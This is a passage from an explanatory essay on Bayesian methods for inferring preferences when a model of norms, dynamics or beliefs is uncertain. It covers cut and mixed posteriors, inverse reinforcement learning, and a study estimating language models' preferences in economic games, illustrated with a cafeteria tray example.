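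Their measure of accuracy, posterior risk, is the loss (for example, the squared distance from the true value) averaged over both the data and the posterior. Under certain conditions, their mixture has a posterior risk no higher than the cut posterior's, however large the error is within this setting. It also does at least as well as the joint posterior when the bias is big enough. When the second module is badly wrong and the sample is large, the mixture becomes the cut posterior.

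One of the conditions requires the first module to have at least three parameters, such as separate norms for three acts, so the cafeteria models with a single norm don't meet it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in a simulation with only one parameter in the first module, the mixture still estimated that parameter at least as well as the cut did. When Frazier and Nott measured the risk for both modules' parameters together, the mixture did slightly worse than the cut at high levels of contamination.

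Another simulation used 100 groups of observations, one of which had an outlying mean, to estimate how noisy that group's observations were. The outlier became less extreme as the number of observations per group grew. The table shows the posterior risk, multiplied by 100, averaged over 500 datasets.

| Observations per group | Cut | Joint | Mixture | Average ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.54 | 8,678.98 | 10.54 | 0.00 |
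| 10 | 3.58 | 4.69 | 2.97 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 1.47 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

With five observations per group, joint estimation performed very badly and the mixture avoided it completely. In the other rows, the mixture beat the better of the two alternatives by about 10% to 30%. A researcher who always used the cut would have lost fairly little in any row.

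The mixture has a drawback when the researcher wants intervals as well as estimates. In Frazier and Nott's setting, only the cut posterior's intervals for φ have the right coverage. Mixing in some of the joint posterior adds a bias of unknown size, which makes the intervals unreliable even if the estimates are better on average.

The right amount of feedback also depends on the question. Frazier and Nott reanalysed archaeological data on whether growing Mesopotamian cities fed themselves by farming more land less intensively. They got a full cut when they chose ω to estimate the effect of a site's size, which was the main question, but values from 0.2 to 1 when they chose it to estimate differences between individual sites. A study of preferences could likewise need different settings for estimating a diner's liking for tidiness and the strength of the norm.

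### Several influence parameters

Kock and colleagues give each suspect part of a model its own influence parameter, rather than using one for all of them. They work with copula models, which describe each variable's distribution separately from the dependence between variables. They want to protect the estimate of the dependence, because any of the separate distributions may be wrong.

Kock and colleagues let each influence parameter take any value from 0 to 1, instead of comparing every possible set of complete cuts. They search for a good combination by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of the settings tried so far to choose the next one. In a simulation with two variables, one of them misspecified, a partial cut did better than a full cut or no cut. It improved the estimates of the dependence between the variables and of the misspecified variable's distribution, but made those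 for the other variable slightly worse.

If the model of why people return trays is better than the model of why they tip, an analyst of norms could use the same idea to let tray returns inform the norm estimate more than tips do. Kock and colleagues show that the influence parameters change both the centre and the width of the posterior, so the choice of these parameters would matter a great deal.

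### Choosing by prediction

Carmona and Nicholls propose choosing the influence parameter by how well the resulting model predicts data. Their procedure returns ordinary Bayesian inference when the model is correctly specified, so considering the alternatives does not make the inference worse in that case.

This works well if prediction is the aim, but in the biased-data example the better predictions came with worse estimates of the norm and the preference. A score based on new acts in the same cafeteria would favour γ = 1, while one based on new ratings would favour the cut. If a score combined the two, the γ it favoured would depend on how many of each the researcher held back. Frazier and Nott make the related criticism that the method with the best predictions varies from example to example, and that it is unclear how predictive scores allow for bias in the parameters. They instead choose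 ω by the expected error in the parameters.

Jacob and colleagues treat the choice as a decision problem. The researcher states what the estimates are for and how to value each outcome, then finds the best action under each candidate distribution. The researcher then compares how well those actions turn out on data held back from the fitting. But nobody observes the preferences θ, so there are no held-back values to compare with the estimates. The nearest substitute is behaviour under a different norm, as when Bellemare and colleagues used estimates from the ultimatum game to predict gifts in the dictator game.

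## Estimating rewards when the environment model is also uncertain

So far, φ has been a norm that affects one choice at a time. People also choose based on what they expect to happen next, so an observer needs a model of how the world, including other people, will respond. A diner who leaves a tray on the table may not care about the mess, or may expect the staff to clear it within a minute. In this section, φ is the model of consequences, and θ is what the person wants to bring about.

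AI researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. This is useful because people often find it easier to demonstrate a task than to write down a reward for it. A machine that has learned the reward can also work out what to do in new surroundings, where copying the old behaviour might fail.

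### From a wrong forecast to a wrong reward

Suppose a diner values a clear table at r. Returning the tray takes 1 unit of effort and always clears the table. If the diner leaves the tray, the staff clear it with probability q. Returning the tray is then worth r − 1 and leaving it is worth r·q, so under the softmax rule with β = 1 the log odds of returning it are r(1 − q) − 1.

The observer watches a very large number of meals and finds that the diner returns the tray 73% of the time, which means log odds of 1. The reward must then be

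r = 2 / (1 − q)

The inferred reward therefore depends on how often the observer thinks the staff clear tables. The last column of the table gives the prediction from each inferred reward for a cafeteria where nobody clears the tables.

| Assumed chance that staff clear the table | Inferred value of a clear table | Predicted returns with no staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 82% |
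| 0.5 | 4 | 95% |
| 0.8 | 10 | over 99.9% |

In the linear model of norms, each unit of error in φ moved the preference estimate by one unit. Here the effect of an error in q depends on the value of q. Raising q from 0 to 0.2 adds 0.5 to the inferred reward, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 10.

This curvature also makes the three estimators give different rewards. Suppose the observer considers q = 0.2 and q = 0.8 equally likely. Plugging in the average, 0.5, gives a reward of 4. The cut posterior puts equal weight on 2.5 and 10, so its mean is 6.25. The plug-in answer is therefore too low as well as too certain. Joint estimation also requires a prior on the reward. With an exponential prior whose mean is 4, which makes larger rewards less likely, the probability of q = 0.8 rises to 0.62 and the mean reward is 5.35. The diner's choices fit both values of q equally well, so this shift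 comes entirely from the prior.

### Looking further ahead

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning deals with long sequences of acts. The standard model describes a person who moves between situations, called states. In each state s the person picks an act a, receives a reward r(s, a), and arrives in a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities are the transition model, or dynamics. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The long-run value of an act is

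Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, b))

The first sum runs over the possible next states and the second over the available acts b. V(s) is the value of being in state s for someone who keeps choosing by the softmax rule. The person picks act a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). This is the rule from the tray example, with long-run value in place of immediate utility. Because each state's value depends on the states that can follow it, a mistake about one part of the environment can change the inferred reward in another.

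Economists studied the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2026) traces the field to John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines. Someone who replaces engines early may find breakdowns very costly, or may expect them to happen often. In 1993, Hotz and Miller introduced a two-step method that avoids re-solving the full planning problem for every candidate reward. The researcher first estimates the transition probabilities and the probability of each choice, then holds them fixed and estimates the rewards.

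Economists usually attribute the randomness in choices to influences the researcher can't see, while computer scientists assume the agent randomises. Under the standard noise assumptions, both accounts give the equations above and the same inferred rewards. The two-step method is plug-in estimation, so it understates the uncertainty in those rewards, as plug-in methods usually do.

### What people avoid is evidence too

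Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, identify a further weakness in estimating transitions first. Skilled people mostly stay in good places and act sensibly, so their behaviour provides few examples of what happens elsewhere. But the researcher needs to know what happens elsewhere to explain why people avoid those places.

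Avoiding a route is evidence about the dynamics. Suppose a walker can cross a forest or go round it over open ground. If each attempt to move forward succeeds with probability 0.3 in the forest and 0.8 in the open, then, ignoring sideways slips, a square of forest takes 3.3 attempts on average and a square of open ground takes 1.25. A walker in a hurry should take the forest route only if it is less than about three eighths as long as the detour. Someone who sees this walker turn down a shortcut half as long as the detour can infer that moves in the forest succeed less than 40% of the time, without seeing any moves there. The observer must know that the walker is in a hurry, because a walker who simply dislikes forests would also go round.

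Herman and colleagues therefore estimate the rewards and the dynamics together. For each step in the data, their method adds up two terms:

log π(a | s) + log P(s′ | s, a)

π is the probability of the chosen act under the softmax rule. It depends on the reward and on the dynamics the walker believes in. P is the true probability of what happened next. The algorithm starts from a rough estimate of the dynamics based on the observed transitions, then adjusts all the parameters in small steps to make the total over all the demonstrations as large as possible. A two-step method would estimate the dynamics from the second term alone. Here the first term lets behaviour revise them as well, which is the kind of feedback that a cut would block.

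Herman and colleagues tested the method by simulating a walker on a map made from a satellite image, using the success rates of 0.3 and 0.8. The reward had two weights, one for the brightness of a square, which favoured roads, and one for reaching the goal. The dynamics had 45 parameters. The joint method predicted new demonstrations better than two methods that relied on the initial estimate of the dynamics, and the difference was statistically significant with more than three demonstrations. Its estimates of the dynamics were also more accurate. Herman and colleagues then applied the estimated rewards and dynamics to a second map. The joint method again did better, and the difference was statistically significant with more than 12 demonstrations.

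The test suited joint estimation. The simulated walker followed exactly the choice rule that the method assumes, and the reward had only two weights. All forest squares shared the same dynamics, so a few moves in one patch of forest gave information about the rest. The researchers also assumed that the walker knew the true dynamics. The results confirm that joint estimation uses limited data well when its model is right, but they don't show what happens when people are wrong about the world.

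### High rewards or high hopes

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, focus on the dynamics that the person believes in. If θ is the reward and φ is this internal model, the posterior is

p(θ, φ | data) ∝ p(θ, φ) · Π π(a | s; θ, φ)

The product runs over all the observed acts. The true dynamics drop out because they affect what happens after an act but not, on this account, the choice itself. Wei and colleagues then use a prior that favours internal models close to the truth:

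p(θ, φ) ∝ exp(λ · Σ log P_φ(s′ | s, a))

P_φ is the probability that the internal model assigns to a transition that really happened, and λ expresses how accurate the researcher thinks the person's beliefs are. Suppose the staff cleared eight of ten abandoned trays. In the prior, these trays count as ten observations of what the diner believes if λ = 1, as one if λ = 0.1, and as none if λ = 0. This prior is unusual because it depends on the data, and it works more like a likelihood raised to a power, as in semi-modular inference.

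Without a restriction like this, the reward and the beliefs can substitute for each other. If a walker keeps heading for one corner of a map, an algorithm can explain this equally well by raising the reward in that corner or by making the walker's internal model more optimistic, so that each step seems more likely to lead somewhere good. Both changes make the observed steps more probable. Wei and colleagues say that the prior reduces this ambiguity "to some extent".

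The example is a grid of 25 squares, where an expert walks from the lower left corner to the upper right, the only square with a reward. Each method used 100 journeys of 50 steps to estimate the reward, expressed as weights on the squares that sum to 1.

| Method | Weight on the goal | Weight on the goal and the two squares beside it |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dynamics first, then reward | 0.36 | 0.39 |
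| Together, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Together, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Together, λ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

Wei and colleagues also simulated journeys under each set of estimates. With λ = 0.001, the simulated walkers often made diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow, and these moves tended to point towards the goal. The algorithm had attributed part of the expert's behaviour to false optimism. The two-step method also produced many diagonal moves, but in random directions. Diagonal moves were less common with larger values of λ.

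Wei and colleagues describe λ = 0.001 as roughly equivalent to Herman and colleagues' method. But in the satellite-map test, Herman and colleagues assumed that the walker's beliefs matched the true dynamics and gave the observed transitions their full weight, which corresponds to λ = 1. The poor result at λ = 0.001 is therefore not evidence against that test.

With a large λ, the observed transitions fix the internal model in the places the expert visited, but the algorithm can still adjust it elsewhere. Its estimates therefore differ from those of the two-step method. The algorithm's objective is highest when the model predicts bad outcomes for departures from the expert's behaviour. A machine that learns from these estimates plans for bad outcomes in unfamiliar situations, which protects it from relying on errors in the model.

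Wei and colleagues' two algorithms outperformed the earlier methods in six of nine tests with simulated robots and came very close to the best in two more. In the ninth, a two-step method with a penalty for entering unfamiliar states was clearly better. These scores measure how well the robots moved, so they are only indirect evidence about the rewards. A model can predict well with the wrong parameters, as the biased-data example showed.

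Wei and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse than the expert such a machine can perform. The limit multiplies errors in predicting the expert's actions by 1/(1 − δ), but its term for errors in the dynamics grows with 1/(1 − δ)². At δ = 0.9 these factors are 10 and 100, and at δ = 0.99 they are 100 and 10,000. The limit is a worst case, but it suggests why mistakes about dynamics matter more when people plan further ahead.

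### True dynamics and believed dynamics

Suppose the staff clear 80% of abandoned trays, but the diner thinks they clear only 20%. The diner acts on that belief, so the true value of a clear table is 2.5. An observer who has measured the staff's behaviour perfectly and plugs in 0.8 will infer 10. Assuming rational expectations caused the same kind of mistake with the ultimatum-game proposers.

The cut posterior doesn't help here. It accounts for uncertainty about how often the staff clear tables, but enough observations remove that uncertainty, and the answer is again 10. The uncertainty that matters is about what the diner believes, and records of the staff's behaviour are weak evidence of that unless the diner has seen the same records.

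Joint estimation does not solve the problem either if the researcher reports only a single best estimate. Every pair of values with r(1 − q) = 2 explains the diner's choices equally well, so under Wei and colleagues' prior, any λ above zero makes q = 0.8 and r = 10 the most probable pair. Wei and colleagues compute only this kind of estimate, though they note that approximating the full posterior is feasible. A full posterior would at least show that both the belief and the reward remain very uncertain when λ is small.

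The observer could separate the two explanations by asking the diner how often the staff clear tables, or by changing what the diner believes. Suppose the cafeteria puts up a sign saying that staff clear 80% of abandoned trays, and the diner believes it. If a clear table is worth 2.5, the diner's return rate will fall from 73% to 38%. If it is worth 10 and the diner already knew this, the rate will stay at 73%. This test assumes that the sign doesn't affect the diner in other ways, for example by suggesting that leaving trays is acceptable.

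### Avoiding the transition model

Estimating transition probabilities becomes impractical when there are very many possible states. Kang and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require them. Under the softmax rule, the log odds between two acts equal the difference between their Q values, so differences in long-run value can be inferred from choices. To recover the values themselves from these differences, the researcher must know the reward for one act, called the anchor action, in every state. In the cafeteria, this might mean assuming that leaving a tray has an immediate reward of zero.

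The remaining quantity is the average value of what follows each act, which Kang and colleagues estimate directly from the next states in the data. Choosing Q values simply to match the observed outcomes would count chance variation as error. If the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, even the correct forecast of 5 is off by 5 every time, for an average squared error of 25. The method therefore trains a second function to predict the average next-state value, uses it to estimate this unavoidable part of the error, and subtracts that part. The reward for an act is then its Q value minus the discounted average value of what follows.

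In simulations that included Rust's bus problem and a version with many more states, the method matched or outperformed existing ones. It still assumes that people choose as if they knew the true dynamics. For the diner with mistaken ideas about the staff, it would return the same wrong answer as plugging in 0.8. It also doesn't provide a transition model. Kang and colleagues point out that researchers need one to predict the effect of new dynamics, though not the effect of a new reward.

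The data impose another limit, since Kang and colleagues can recover rewards only for states that people reach. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, study what a researcher can conclude from a fixed set of records. Because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, they score each candidate instead of trying to find the true one. The score is how much the person would lose by acting as observed rather than optimally if that candidate were the true reward.

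This score can fail to distinguish between rewards that differ on acts nobody tries. Lazzati and colleagues describe an expert who always takes the first of three options. One candidate reward rates the second option 0.01 higher than the first, and another does the same for the third. Both rewards get the same score, although the best option is different under each.

Gaps in the records create a further problem, because the score depends on what the untried acts would have led to. Suppose every diner in the records returned the tray, so nobody knows whether the staff would have cleared it. Under the candidate reward r = 3, returning is worth 2 and leaving is worth 3q, so returning is optimal if q is below two thirds. If the staff always cleared tables, diners would lose 1 unit by returning their trays. The candidate's score could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and more records of the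 same kind would not narrow the range. Lazzati and colleagues show that "robust" versions of the score are needed when the records are fixed.

When the records do contain an act, the rarer it is, the more data an observer needs to learn what follows from it. In Lazzati and colleagues' guarantee for small environments, the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest combination of state and act that the records cover. If one diner in a hundred leaves a tray, an observer has to watch about 2,500 diners to see what happens to 25 abandoned trays. An observer who can intervene would do better to leave 25 trays and watch what happens. That experiment would show how the staff behave, but not how the diners think the staff behave.

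### Language models with a known partner

A researcher can also remove doubt about an agent's beliefs by telling it how others will act. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did this with three language models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B). Each model played short games with a scripted partner, choosing a whole number from 0 to 10 in each round. The partner followed a rule, such as playing a fixed number or copying the model's last move. The instructions stated this rule, and Abels and colleagues used the same rule when inferring the model's preferences.

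There were three games. In a public goods game, each token a player contributes costs that player money but raises the pair's total earnings. In a collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of their money if together they contribute too little. In a common-pool resource game, both players draw on a shared stock that can collapse. Each game also had an environmental outcome that did not affect anyone's earnings.

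The preference θ consists of weights on the player's own money, the partner's money, the gap between them and the environment. Abels and colleagues estimated it together with five parameters for imperfect decisions:

- how reliably the model picks the better option
- how much it discounts later rounds
- how often it looks only one round ahead
- how strongly it tends to repeat its last move
- how often it chooses at random

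A language model might contribute little because it gives little weight to its partner's earnings, or because it fails to look past the current round. The joint posterior allows for both explanations, and averaging over the decision parameters makes the preference estimates reflect uncertainty about those parameters.

Abels and colleagues gave the models 24 sets of instructions about what to value, 23 of which implied definite weights, and tested predictions on scenarios left out of the estimation. The joint model predicted choices significantly better, on all six measures of accuracy in every game, than a version that took the instructed preferences as given and estimated only the decision parameters. Estimating the preferences while assuming nearly perfect planning also gave worse predictions than the joint model. Both parts of the joint model therefore improved prediction, but this doesn't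 prove that it separated them correctly. Abels and colleagues say that joint estimation doesn't establish a unique separation.

A harder test used the preferences and decision parameters estimated in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. The benchmark was a nearly perfect planner given the instructed preferences. In most comparisons, the transferred estimates predicted choices correctly more often than the benchmark. They did modestly worse only when predicting the resource game with Qwen, and when using resource game estimates to predict the public goods game with Muse. Estimates from the collective-risk game worked best for predicting both other games.

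The transferred estimates also gave the observed choices higher probabilities than the benchmark did in every comparison, but Abels and colleagues explain that the size of this advantage mainly reflects the benchmark's certainty. A planner that almost never errs gives very little probability to any act except the one it ranks highest, so its score drops sharply whenever a different act is observed. Because the preferences and decision parameters were transferred together, the test doesn't show how much of the success came from the preferences.

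Some estimates varied widely between games. When the models were instructed to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on it averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the resource game. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the resource game, or the assumed utility function may have fitted that game less well.

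The estimates also differed from those that Abels and colleagues obtained with 15 standard choice tasks, most of them designed for people. In these tasks, all three models appeared to weight their own and the other person's money about equally when given no instructions about what to value, but in the games the estimated weight on the partner's money was close to zero. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because predictions from the tasks understated how much the models earned for themselves even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

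None of these results includes uncertainty about the partner, because the design removes it. Suppose each token contributed in a public goods game returns 0.5 to the contributor and 0.7 to the partner. A selfish player who expects the partner to copy each move should contribute in every round but the last, since a token costs 0.5 now and brings back 0.7 in the next round. An observer who thinks the partner's moves are fixed would count only the cost, and could explain the contributions only by inferring that at least 42% of the weight the player gives to money goes to the partner's earnings, when the true figure is zero. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that with unknown partners, wrong expectations could end up in the inferred preferences in this way.

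Disclosing the partner's rule to a language model resolves the uncertainty only if the model understands the rule and acts on it. If the model misreads the rule, it will have wrong expectations about the partner, and their effect on its choices will be attributed to a preference or a planning error. Researchers could check for this by asking each model to predict the partner's next move before it chooses its own.
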